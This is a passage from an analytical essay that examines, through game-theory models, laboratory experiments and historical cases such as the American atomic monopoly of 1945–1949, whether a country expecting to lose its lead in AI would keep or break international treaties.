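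The hardest requirement to meet is that B would itself have kept the treaty once it was ahead. A is deterred by the difference between how B would treat a country that had kept the treaty and one that had broken it. Suppose B, once ahead, would take M a year even from a country that had kept it. The limit on A's yearly gain is then dh(L − M)/(1 − d). If B would treat A equally badly either way, A has no reason to hold back, however soon it expects to lose its lead.

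American officials have little evidence about M for China. The United States has kept the lead in AI since 2023, so nobody has seen how China treats other countries when it leads. Officials who assume the worst will conclude that restraint now would gain them nothing later.

### If the contest has a final winner

The prospect of losing a lead may also fail to deter cheating if everyone expects the contest for the lead to end. Suppose countries A and B both know that A will lead for five years, B for the next five, and A forever after that. During its final lead, A has nothing to fear, so it breaks the treaty. B expects this and knows that A will eventually exploit it whether or not it complies, so B breaks the treaty during its own five years. A expects that too, so it breaks the treaty at the start.

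Adding more changes of leader would not help if both sides knew which would be the last. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, because it starts from the final move and works back to the present.

The argument is weaker if nobody knows which change of leader will be the last. Let q be the chance that B's lead is permanent. If it is permanent, B exploits A regardless of A's record, so the record matters only with probability 1 − q. If we ignore any later changes of leader, the limit on A's yearly gain becomes dh(1 − q)L/(1 − d). With h and q both at 0.5 and d at 0.9, the limit is 2.25L, half its value if B's lead were sure to be temporary.

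A belief that AI will soon produce a permanent winner is therefore bad for agreements, even if the current leader doubts it will win.

### Parties that take turns in power

Political economists have studied a similar problem in domestic politics, where parties know that they will lose office sooner or later. *Macroeconomic Policy in a Two-party System as a Repeated Game* (Alesina 1987) models two parties that disagree about inflation and unemployment. If each follows its own preferences in office, the economy swings with the elections. Because the parties face each other repeatedly, each can give up some of what it wants while in office in return for the other doing the same, which can reduce or even eliminate the swings.

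*Political Compromise* (Acemoglu, 2022), a set of lecture notes by the economist Daron Acemoglu, presents a simpler model related to Alesina's work. Policy is a point on a line, and the typical voter's favourite point is zero. The ruling party's favourite is a distance *a* to one side, and its rival's is a distance *b* to the other. A party's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the actual policy and its favourite.

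If the ruling party always chooses the voters' favourite policy, it bears a cost of a² every term. If it chooses its own, it bears no cost that term, but the voters then put its rival in office for good, and the cost is (a + b)² in every later term. It therefore moderates if

d ≥ a²/(a + b)²

When *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, the discount factor must be at least 0.44. If *b* rises to 1.9, 0.26 is enough. A more extreme rival gives the ruling party more reason to moderate.

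A will not necessarily behave better if B is more hostile. In Acemoglu's model, voters enforce restraint by keeping the ruling party in office as a reward for it. Nobody can reward A in this way, because B's progress in AI does not depend on whether A keeps the treaty. If B is hostile to everyone, its hostility raises both M and L.

*The dynamics of political compromise* (Dixit, Grossman and Gul, 2000) comes closer to the treaty because its parties restrain each other without help from voters. In every period, the party in power can divide a pie of fixed size between the two parties as it likes, and each party's strength rises and falls at random. In the best arrangement that both will keep, the ruling party's share depends on its present strength and on whether it has been even stronger since it last took power, so a party past its peak still benefits from the concessions it won at its peak.

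This suggests that an equal division may be the wrong treaty when one country has a lead. If A would break a treaty that gave it half the asteroids, it might keep one that gave it 60 percent, and B might prefer that to getting nothing. On this model, B should also expect A to retain its larger share for some time after its lead starts to shrink.

Dixit, Grossman and Gul also find that constitutional supermajority rules, which are meant to restrain the party in power, can lead to less compromise. Such rules protect whoever is out of power, so a party that expects to lose office may have less to fear from having governed harshly. In the earlier condition, this means a lower L. Treaties that protect weak countries could conceivably have the same side effect.

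### Does it help if power changes hands more often?

The clearest result comes from *Power fluctuations and political economy* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2011). In its model, several groups work to produce goods, and the group in power decides how to divide them. It cannot bind itself or its successors. Ideally, each group's work and consumption would stay the same from year to year, whoever was in power. But the ruling group may prefer to take everything. If it takes everything, the other groups stop working, and from then on each group has only what it can produce for itself while in power.

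Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the set of ideal arrangements that the groups can sustain shrinks as power becomes more persistent. Under an ideal arrangement, everyone's consumption stays the same whoever holds power, so the value of keeping the arrangement stays the same too. But breaking it is worth more to a group that is likely to stay in power, because that group will do fairly well after the breach.

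The table uses their formula to illustrate the size of this effect. It shows the value of the future to a ruling group that has just broken the arrangement. The example assumes that there are two groups, that the discount factor is 0.9, and that after a breach a group's well-being is 1 in each year it is in power and 0 in each year it is not.

| Chance of staying in power each year | Value of the future after a breach |
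|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 60% | 5.1 |
| 90% | 6.4 |
| 100% | 10.0 |

After breaking an agreement, a group that is sure to stay in power is twice as well off as one that has an even chance of holding power each year. The agreement would therefore have to offer the secure group considerably more to keep it from cheating.

The idea that turnover encourages restraint is much older than the proof. Acemoglu and colleagues quote Aristotle's remark that one aspect of liberty is "being ruled and ruling in turn".

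The economists Mancur Olson and Martin McGuire reached the opposite conclusion, that a secure ruler governs better than an insecure one. They compared a "roving bandit", who takes everything from a place and moves on, with a "stationary bandit", who stays and rules it. The stationary bandit leaves people enough to make work worthwhile, because he will be there to rob them again next year.

Acemoglu is sceptical that rulers steal less when they stay in power for longer, since long-lived dictators such as Mobutu in Zaire and Mugabe in Zimbabwe were among the most kleptocratic. He also discusses a study of armed groups in eastern Congo, which tried harder to conquer areas rich in coltan when its price rose. Coltan ore is hard to hide from a tax collector, so this fits the idea that bandits settle down to collect taxes, but Acemoglu points out that the groups may simply have gone where there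 was more to steal.

Both theories can be right about different actors. Olson and McGuire's bandit gains nothing from a place after he leaves it, so a shorter stay leads him to take more. The groups in the 2011 model are still there after they lose power, and others can reward or punish them. Frequent turnover therefore encourages restraint only in actors that will face the consequences after losing power.

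A country that loses its lead in AI will still have territory, trade and citizens for a rival to harm, so frequent changes in which country leads could make a national government more careful. But by then its president will have retired and its leading AI company may have gone bankrupt, so frequent turnover of presidents or leading companies could make the people who decide for the country more reckless.

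More turnover doesn't benefit everyone, either. Acemoglu and colleagues simulated two groups whose chance of staying in power was either 90 or 60 percent in each period. Before anyone knew which group would rule first, both preferred 60 percent. Once in power, a group with a small share under the arrangement did better if power was persistent, because its threat to take everything was then worth more. A group with a large share did better if power was less persistent, because the other group would then demand smaller concessions when it took over.

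For this reason, Acemoglu and colleagues do not expect societies to move towards more frequent turnover on their own. Although economic distortions are less serious overall in societies where power changes hands often, they add in their 2009 working paper that distortions decline while one group stays in power for a long time. Presumably the group's agreed share grows while it rules, so it has less to gain by seizing the rest.

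In the models of Dixit and colleagues and of Acemoglu and colleagues, the chance that a party or group loses power does not depend on whether it has cheated. A leader in AI, however, might cheat in order to stay ahead.

### Repeated games in the laboratory

Economists have tested whether people behave better when they expect to meet again. They usually use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

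Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play the prisoner's dilemma for money, anonymously on computers. In one version, each player earned 65 points per round if both cooperated and 35 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheat earned 100 and the other player 10. In half of the sessions, somebody rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the same pair would play another. In the other half, everyone knew the number of rounds in advance. Dal Bó matched that number to the average length of the games that ended at random, to separate the effect of an open-ended game from the effect of a longer one.

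| Chance of another round | Average rounds | Cooperation when the die ends the game | Cooperation in the last round when the length is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 27% | 7% |
| 3/4 | 4 | 38% | 11% |

The students cooperated about four times as often when there was a three-in-four chance of another round as when there was only a single round. When they knew a round was the last, they cooperated about as rarely as strangers who met only once.

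Backward reasoning, applied strictly, rules out cooperation from the first round of a fixed game, but 35 percent of the students cooperated in the first round of the four-round games. Cooperation in these games declined as the students gained experience, though it never reached zero. Two governments that expected a final winner might likewise keep an agreement for a while, then break it as the end approached.

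Dal Bó also varied the payoffs, which tests the condition derived above fairly directly. Here h equals 1, because the victim can always retaliate in the next round. In the version just described, a player who cheats a cooperator gains 35 points once, but loses 30 points a round compared with cooperation if the other player then cheats in every later round. When the chance of another round is one half, the expected total loss is 30 points, so cheating leaves the player better off. In the second version, the gain is 25 points and the expected loss is still 30, so cheating leaves the player worse off. Both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds in the first version and 19 percent in the second.

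The condition correctly predicted the direction of the change, but it predicted far more cooperation than occurred. In the second version, players still failed to reach mutual cooperation in four-fifths of the rounds, although both would have earned more from it.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, surveyed later experiments and found the same thing on a larger scale. They pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants, who each played several games with different partners. The next table gives the share who cooperated in the first round of a game.

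| Could cooperation be self-enforcing? | First game | Seventh game |
|---|---|---|
| No | 34% | 14% |
| Yes | 51% | 49% |

With experience, people learned to cheat where cheating was to their advantage, but most did not learn to cooperate where cooperation could have lasted. Whether they cooperated depended a good deal on how much they lost by trusting a cheat. In two experiments with the same seven-in-eight chance of another round, 86 percent cooperated in one and about a third in the other. In the experiment with less cooperation, the gain from cheating was somewhat larger, but the loss from cooperating with a cheat was about ten times as large.

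That is discouraging for AI treaties, since a country that keeps its word while its rival secretly races ahead could lose a great deal. A and B might each break the treaty as a precaution, even if both would honour it once they were sure of each other.

Participants also became more forgiving when they could not observe each other's choices reliably. In one experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette discuss, the computer had a one-in-eight chance of reversing a player's choice. Many players then waited for two or three bad results in a row before they retaliated, or went back to cooperating after a short punishment. This prevents feuds over accidents, but it also means that a real cheat suffers less than under the permanent punishment in the condition above, so L is smaller when breaches are hard to verify.

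These experiments support the general claim that expecting to deal with each other again can restrain people even when no authority governs them. But the players were students playing for about $19, so their behavior may be a poor guide to that of states. They were also equally strong and could always retaliate in the next round. None of them had a period of immunity from retaliation, as a leader in AI might, so the experiments do not test the part of the argument that depends on h.

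A further difficulty is that people apparently have to learn how much the future matters. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that, for one set of payoffs, raising the chance of another round from about 10 to about 90 percent increases cooperation only from 49 to 62 percent in people's first game, but from 20 to 81 percent by their fifteenth. Governments will not get fifteen attempts at the transition to advanced AI, though they do have a long history of dealing with one another.

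### The fear of being next

A leader with nothing to fear from its victims may still have reason to fear its partners. In the essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Forethought's Tom Davidson considers 100 people who each control one percent of the economy. If the larger of two economies always outgrows the smaller, 51 people can form a trading bloc and leave the other 49 behind. But then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on.

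If the process continues to its end, it leaves 14 people, then eight, five, three and finally two, neither of whom can outgrow the other. The other 98 have become economically irrelevant. Someone who does not know whether they will be among the last two still has an expected share of one percent, but now has a 98 percent chance of ending up with almost nothing. Most people would presumably rather stay as they were, so they may refuse to join the first bloc if they foresee this.

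Whether the fear makes a leader keep its agreements depends on what would happen next. For example, suppose three countries have 35, 33 and 32 percent of world output. Any two could together outgrow the third. But the larger of the two could then outgrow its partner, so the smaller partner should refuse to team up, and all three are safe.

Suppose there is a fourth country, so that the shares are 27, 26, 24 and 23 percent. Any three can exclude the fourth, and they need not worry about each other afterwards, because three countries of similar size are safe by the reasoning just given. The fear of setting a precedent therefore no longer protects every country.

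Davidson gives four reasons why the fear might not stop a bloc. Its members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology, such as democracy, and doubt that any smaller group among them could unite around a similar cause. They might use AI to make binding promises that they will never split. Or the bloc might be a single country, whose government could stop half of the economy from breaking away. He finds the arguments from ideology and government power especially compelling.

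The argument from government power is convincing if A can outgrow B alone, because A then need not worry that its own provinces will copy the example. But A may need other countries' help. The United States, for example, still needs Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese chips. If the Netherlands and Taiwan feared that they would be excluded next, they could refuse to help exclude anyone else.

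Ideology seems a weaker safeguard. Democracies have had bitter trade disputes with one another, and a country that is democratic when it joins the bloc may not stay democratic. A shared enemy also helps hold an alliance together, but this bloc would have made its enemy irrelevant.

If AI let the members of a bloc make binding promises never to exclude one another, A could presumably use the same technology to make a binding promise not to exclude B in the first place, but it would still need a reason to want to.

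## When does the same prospect make a leader break them?

A leader that expects to fall behind may decide to use its lead while it lasts. Political scientists trace this to a **commitment problem**, in which a side cannot credibly promise today to do something it will have no reason to do after power has shifted.

War between rational states is puzzling because it destroys some of what they are fighting over. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) models two states whose relative strength changes over time and shows that some peaceful division would always suit both better than fighting. But a side that is growing stronger will later be able to demand more, and no authority can hold it to the old terms. The declining side foresees this and may start a preventive war, attacking before its advantage is gone. Some Americans urged this while only the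 United States had the atomic bomb. In the space treaty, Country A becomes the declining side once B's AI starts to catch up.

### Fighting now or later

Suppose the solar system yields a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow, and nothing after that. If A and B fight, the winner takes everything from then on, but the fight destroys a tenth of it. A would win with a chance of 0.9 today but only 0.3 tomorrow. For A, fighting today is worth

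0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62

where the second 0.9 is the fraction of the prizes that survives.

To keep the peace, B can concede at most today's whole prize, worth 1. Tomorrow B will need to concede only what A could then get by fighting, 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.27 to A, so A fights.

B can expect only 0.18 from the fight, so both sides would prefer a peaceful split that gave A 1.7 and B 0.3. But that split would require B to hand over all of today's prize and then 0.7 of tomorrow's, when A could no longer extract more than 0.27. B may promise to do this and even mean it, but A has no reason to rely on the promise.

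Now suppose A's chance of winning falls only to 0.85. A could then get 0.765 tomorrow, so waiting is worth up to 1.765 to A. B can keep the peace by conceding about 86 percent of today's prize, which is better for B than fighting.

The speed of the decline matters as well as its size. Let the prize return every year for ever, and let A value next year's payoffs at 0.9 of this year's. If q is A's present chance of winning, a fight is worth 9q to A. If the chance will be q′ next year, B must concede this much now to keep A from attacking:

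9q − 0.9 × 9q′

B can concede at most 1 in any year, which is that year's entire prize. If A's chance drops from 0.9 to 0.3 in one year, B would have to concede 5.67, so there is war. If the same drop takes 30 years, at two percentage points a year, B can concede enough every year to prevent war, although it must give up 97 percent of the first year's prize.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) proves a general version of this result. Bargaining breaks down if power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups and long civil wars, where one side is also strong only for a while and uses its strength to "lock in" a share of future benefits.

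This can happen even if neither side misjudges the other's strength or aims, and even if A does not expect B to attack later. Fearon writes that the declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept". His main example is July 1914, when German leaders were worried about the growth of Russia's army. He thinks this worry made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

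AI could make the shift unusually abrupt. On the path that Gan derived from the AI Futures Project's example, a six-month lag becomes a very large gap in ability, which then closes within six months. If military strength closely tracked AI ability, which is far from certain, A would have about six months between its greatest advantage and parity. B could hardly concede enough in that time to make waiting worthwhile for A.

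What B concedes also matters, because chips, factories and AI models are themselves sources of power. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which states bargain over territory that has military value. The states avoid war as long as small concessions shift power only slightly, because the weaker side can concede gradually. Bargaining can fail when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts power sharply. A shipment of chips would presumably shift power only slightly, while a copy of the best model's weights could shift it sharply.

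The model depends on the winner keeping what it wins, so preventive action is tempting only if its results would outlast A's lead. If B could reverse the results of a treaty breach after catching up, A would face the later punishment that can make a leader keep its word.

### Breaches that prolong the lead

The previous section's condition for keeping the treaty assumed that A would lose its lead at the same rate whatever it did. But A might break the treaty to stay ahead, for example by sabotaging B's data centres or secretly continuing research that both sides had agreed to pause.

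Suppose A has a 0.5 chance of losing its lead each year if it keeps the treaty, but only a 0.02 chance if it breaks it. Since B punishes A only for a breach, what counts is the chance of losing the lead after one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the largest yearly gain that A would give up to keep the treaty is no longer 4.5L but

0.9 × 0.02 × L / (1 − 0.9) = 0.18L

where L is the yearly loss A suffers once B can punish it. After the breach, A can expect to lead for 50 years instead of two, so a gain one twenty-fifth as large is enough to tempt it.

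This still assumes that A loses nothing by being overtaken peacefully. If B, once ahead, would take M a year even from an A that had kept its word, A also has to count that loss against keeping the treaty. With the same numbers, the limit becomes roughly

0.18L − 0.97M

The limit falls below zero once M is more than about a fifth of L. A would then break the treaty even if it gained nothing except a longer lead. A government that expects bad treatment from whoever takes the lead next therefore has a strong motive to keep the lead itself, however much it also fears punishment.

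A would have to be confident that the breach would work. If it saw an even chance that sabotage would achieve nothing and leave its chance of being overtaken at 0.5 a year, the limit (with M at zero) would rise from 0.18L to 0.94L. Such doubt would be reasonable, because Chinese developers have matched most American models within months despite years of American chip controls, and nobody has shown that an attack would set back a rival with its own researchers and factories for decades. But a leader in a hurry might overestimate its chances.

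Judging by these numbers, some breaches also seem much more dangerous to a treaty than others. If A mined a few asteroids beyond its share, it would gain something, but B would still be on course to overtake it. If A instead seized the material B needed to build its own fleet, A would be less likely ever to have to answer for it.

### When a long future makes conflict more likely

Most research on cooperation treats giving more weight to the future as helpful, but it can make conflict more likely when power is shifting. In the example with two prizes, A kept the peace when its chance of winning was due to fall from 0.9 to 0.85. If the prizes return every year forever and A's discount factor is 0.9, fighting is worth 8.1 and waiting is worth at most 7.9, so A attacks. A would lose something every year from being weaker, but B can still compensate it only out of the current year's prize.

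Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), tested this with students who bargained anonymously by computer. In each pair, one player was about to become stronger. That player proposed how to divide a dollar, and the other could accept or force a lottery for the whole dollar, which cost each of them 20 cents. The rising player had a 30 percent chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 70 percent chance in every later one. The winner also got the whole dollar in each remaining round.

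After each round, the computer decided at random whether the pair would continue, with a 30 percent chance of continuing for one group of 36 students and a 70 percent chance for another group of 36. At 30 percent, the theory predicts that the rising player will offer 73 cents in the first round and the other player will accept. At 70 percent, it predicts that no offer will be enough, because even the whole dollar would not make up for the other player's weaker position afterward.

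Each student met every other student in the session, then went through all the pairings again. The table gives the results from the second time through, when the students knew the game better.

| First-round offers that players rejected | 30% chance of another round | 70% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of 70 cents or more | 35% | 61% |

The longer future led to more conflict, as predicted. The difference across all offers is weak evidence on its own (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test), and there was no difference the first time through. But the difference for generous offers is large and unlikely to be due to chance. These offers matter most, because a player with the short future should accept them.

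The theory did much worse at predicting how often people would fight. It predicted that nobody would reject the first offer when the future was short, yet half did. One reason is that the rising players offered less than predicted, 63 cents on average. Students almost always rejected offers of less than half, whichever group they were in. *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (2017) reports two later experiments that measured how strongly people's skin reacted to changes in bargaining power and also found that people reject offers in such situations.

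Dal Bó's students were equally strong in every round, and they cooperated more when another round was likely. Tingley's players were not equally strong in every round, and a higher chance of another round made conflict between them more likely. A leader in AI is closer to Tingley's players, although those players could not extend their advantage by cheating and did not have to guess when it would end.

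A long future can also keep the parties from agreeing on terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states usually have to agree on one of many possible deals before they can enforce it. The longer they expect a deal to last, the more each side gains from slightly better terms, and the more reason it has to hold out for them. For example, an extra 1 percent of the asteroids' yearly output, received forever, is worth 10 percent of one year's output to a government with a discount factor of 0.9, but only 2 percent to one with a discount factor of 0.5.

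If B expects to catch up, it has a further reason to delay, because its bargaining position will improve. A would want to sign quickly. Both could sincerely want a treaty and still spend the years of A's lead arguing over percentages, while A's reason to act alone grew stronger.

### Might the follower strike first?

Before A's lead becomes decisive, B is instead the side whose position is about to collapse, and A cannot credibly promise not to exploit its coming strength. A LessWrong post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to this period and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence.

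Repeated dealings do little to protect an agreement if the betrayed side might never recover. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to share a town, the victim of a successful ambush can't punish the shooter.

Fearon also works out how large the advantage of striking first must be to rule out peace. Suppose A would have a 90 percent chance of winning if it attacked first and a 50 percent chance if B did. The difference is 40 percentage points, so a division that neither side wants to overturn exists only if the combined costs of fighting are at least 40 percent of the prize. The costs of a war between nuclear powers would presumably be far higher. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out peace entirely, but they shrink the range of deals that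 can hold.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace by deterring states from making an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made such a bid, its rivals would disable the project, by covert cyberattack if possible and by striking data centres if necessary. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that this standoff already exists.

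For sabotage to deter A, B must be able to tell when A's project becomes dangerous, and A must know what would provoke an attack. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that both conditions are hard to meet. Sarah Kreps expects the danger of miscalculation to be greatest during a long period before AI reaches human level, when states are unsure of each other's abilities. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so a state could tell them apart only by intruding on its rival's economic and military secrets.

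Sabotage also differs from nuclear retaliation in that the victim can rebuild. If B's attack delays A by six months and A then moves its computers underground, B has used up its best opportunity and made an enemy. B may also be able to hide its part in an attack, which would make it harder for A to deter sabotage by threatening retaliation. A might also suspect B whenever a data centre failed.

Analysts disagree about how likely preventive attacks are. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme and Burdette and colleagues (2025) at the low one. In the RAND collection, Fearon argues that B has a reason not to attack, because even human-level AI would not let A reliably destroy the nuclear forces of a well-prepared rival. A could never rehearse the attack under real conditions, and B could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from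 outside networks. If B can still deter an invasion after losing the AI race, it has much less reason to risk a war now.

B may still attack if it wrongly fears that A will soon be capable of a disarming strike. Karl Mueller's essay in the same collection describes three ways for A to lower this risk. A can hide and harden its AI facilities so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive by sharing technology or information. Hiding and hardening facilities could easily backfire, because a country that buries its data centres looks as if it is preparing something its rivals would want to stop.

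### How could a leader show restraint?

Patell and Guest focus on reassuring rivals that the United States would not threaten their survival. American statements and conduct today are poor evidence of that, because the United States might behave differently once nobody could stop it. Its leaders may also be replaced or change their minds.

A signal of good intentions is informative only if an aggressive state would be unwilling to send it. Spending a lot of money to show good faith fails this test because an aggressive state would spend it too. It gains even more than a peaceful state from avoiding a preventive attack, and the money already spent would not restrain it later. The state must instead face a penalty that applies only if it breaks its promise. In Patell and Guest's formal model, such a penalty works if it is at least as large as the gain an aggressive government would expect from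 dominance.

Their proposals range from new procedures to technologies that do not exist yet.

| Measure | How it could reassure a rival | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules that developers train AI models to follow | Models would be more likely to refuse to help with an attack | Training sometimes fails, and a later government could change the rules |
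| Build chips that prevent AI from having certain abilities | The leader's AI would lack the most threatening skills | Development may take several years, and general research could still produce weapons |
| Require the president to consult Congress before a first strike | Breaking the promise would cost more politically | A badly worded law might not cover a short attack carried out by machines |
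| Place valuable assets with a third party (escrow) | The leader would forfeit them if it attacked | A large sum today may be trivial to a country with powerful AI, which might also seize the assets back |
| Build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | The leader could not use them to strike first | They would have to make up much of the arsenal, and either side might deceive their sensors |
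| Install switches that shut down the leader's own military data centres if it strikes first | The attack would punish the attacker automatically | A rival might fake the trigger |

Patell and Guest think no single near-term measure would be enough, though several together might be. They acknowledge that the last three are far outside what governments now consider, and that the United States seems very unlikely to accept them today.

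Restrictions on AI systems also have to cover what those systems help create. A model that refuses to plan an invasion might still do the research behind a new weapon, or help build a successor that does not refuse. Rivals would also need to be sure that the United States had no secret data centre running an unrestricted model, which could require tracking large amounts of American computing hardware.

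The escrow proposal fits a temporary lead best. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. Or it could deposit other assets and get them back some years after its AI reached an agreed level. This would give it a reason to hold back during those years, and its rivals could use the time to catch up or negotiate.

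Reassurance is also much easier if rivals are unsure that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States wants to use one. They may then need only somewhat more confidence to decide against war. But even modest measures meant to reassure rivals can alarm them. If the Pentagon announced new limits on weapons designed by AI, rivals might conclude that it was close to having such weapons.

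Most of this analysis concerns B's fear of A, but Patell and Guest also model an aggressive leader that fears its rival might develop powerful AI of its own if the leader doesn't use its advantage. Suppose dominance is worth 10 to such a leader, and it expects a loss of 5 if it holds back. The penalty needed to restrain it then rises from 10 to at least 15, because by keeping its promise the leader gives up the gain and also suffers the loss it fears.

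If this leader would lose only 3 from a preventive war, it would rather fight at once than accept a penalty of 15. B would infer from its refusal that it was aggressive, and would attack. The prospect of losing the lead may reduce how much reassurance a rival needs, but it makes an aggressive leader harder to restrain.

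## What did earlier leaders do with leads they expected to lose?

A leader that expects to be overtaken may treat its rivals well beforehand, or it may use its advantage while it lasts. A few past leaders were in roughly this position. The closest parallel is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs and its intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to build one within a few years.

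### How long past leads lasted

China made silk for more than two thousand years before anyone else learned how, and it executed people who revealed the method or took silkworms abroad. Leads have become much shorter since then. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both pursued between the 1940s and the 1970s.

| Technology | Leader | Follower | Approximate lag |
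|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
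| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The Soviet hydrogen bomb has two possible dates because the 1953 device got only part of its energy from fusion. Counting that device would cut the Soviet lag to about nine months.

Three of the lags were four months or less, and the other three were at least three years. In the short cases, both countries had been working on large rockets for years, so the follower was about to succeed anyway. Before it could build an atomic bomb, the Soviet Union had to create an industry to process uranium and make plutonium. A short lag may therefore mean only that two rivals started at about the same time. China's lag in AI, roughly four to nine months, falls between the two groups.

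Bostrom's list probably makes leads look shorter than they usually are, because both superpowers badly wanted everything on it. Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) also covers technologies that most countries never tried to copy. Horowitz argues that an innovation spreads slowly if it costs a lot of money or requires armed forces to reorganise. Aircraft carriers do both, and according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, most navies preferred to counter them with submarines and anti-ship missiles. The United States has therefore kept its lead in carriers for generations, but the lead is worth less because rivals can counter carriers without building their own.

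Nuclear weapons are expensive but require little reorganisation. Even crude ones are extremely powerful, so a country that is far behind can still deter an attack.

A leader can also undermine its own lead. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, outclassed every earlier battleship, including those in Britain's own large fleet. Germany had fewer old ships to replace, so it gained on Britain after a period of inferiority.

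In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have since become much harder to copy. Other scholars had assumed that rising states catch up cheaply by using the leader's research, especially now that information travels so easily. Gilli and Gilli think weapons have grown so complex that this advantage is more than cancelled out. Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to the *Dreadnought*, but China has struggled to match American fighter jets. One reason is that engineers cannot write down much of what they know. Such knowledge can hardly be stolen, according to the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who are quoted in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks.

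Countries that cannot copy a weapon can still buy it. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, and that governments would not need treaties against the spread of weapons if technical barriers were high enough.

Their argument applies better to chips than to AI models, because everything a finished model has learned is written down in its weights. Training the next model takes more unwritten skill, and making advanced chips takes a great deal. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz predicted that commercially developed AI would spread quickly to armed forces and make early leads hard to keep. He was writing about narrow AI, which does single tasks, but today's general-purpose models are also commercial products.

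A very large lead might be harder to close. Gan's model of how rivals catch up assumed that a follower gains more from copying the further behind it is. Bostrom compares the follower to a cyclist who rides in the leader's slipstream but loses that shelter after falling too far behind. If Bostrom is right, Gan's assumption holds only until the gap reaches a certain size.

### How long Americans expected to keep the bomb to themselves

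General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, told Congress that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build an atomic bomb, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010). He did not believe the country's industry could give Soviet scientists the support they needed. President Harry Truman thought the Soviets would never build one, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

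Intelligence analysts expected a shorter monopoly. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces their estimates.

| Date of American estimate | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Same as in July 1948 |

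The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these estimates. Over three years, the analysts' estimates had become more precise but less accurate. In July 1948, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* called mid-1950 only "remotely possible" for the first Soviet bomb. An assessment from the Air Force's intelligence directorate, dated six weeks before the test, also gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, according to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents. That conflicts with Marginal Revolution's claim that the Air Force got the date right.

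Espionage explains part of the error. Burr estimates that it saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without it, the test would presumably have come between mid-1950 and mid-1951, within the range the CIA gave in 1946. The Soviets also knew for certain that a bomb could work, which the Americans had not known when they began.

The analysts' other large mistake was to conclude that a shortage of uranium would hold the Soviets back, even with German scientists and stolen secrets. The United States and Britain had bought up the best foreign ore and restricted exports of equipment for processing it, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore of its own. But the Soviets were mining ore in the Urals that was poor but usable.

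The CIA had a good clue that it was wrong. A source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal. The United States made three to five tons of it a year. The shipments implied far more uranium than the analysts thought existed, but the analysts trusted the geological surveys instead. Steury gives several possible explanations, including that most of the analysts were scientists who preferred hard data to reports from spies.

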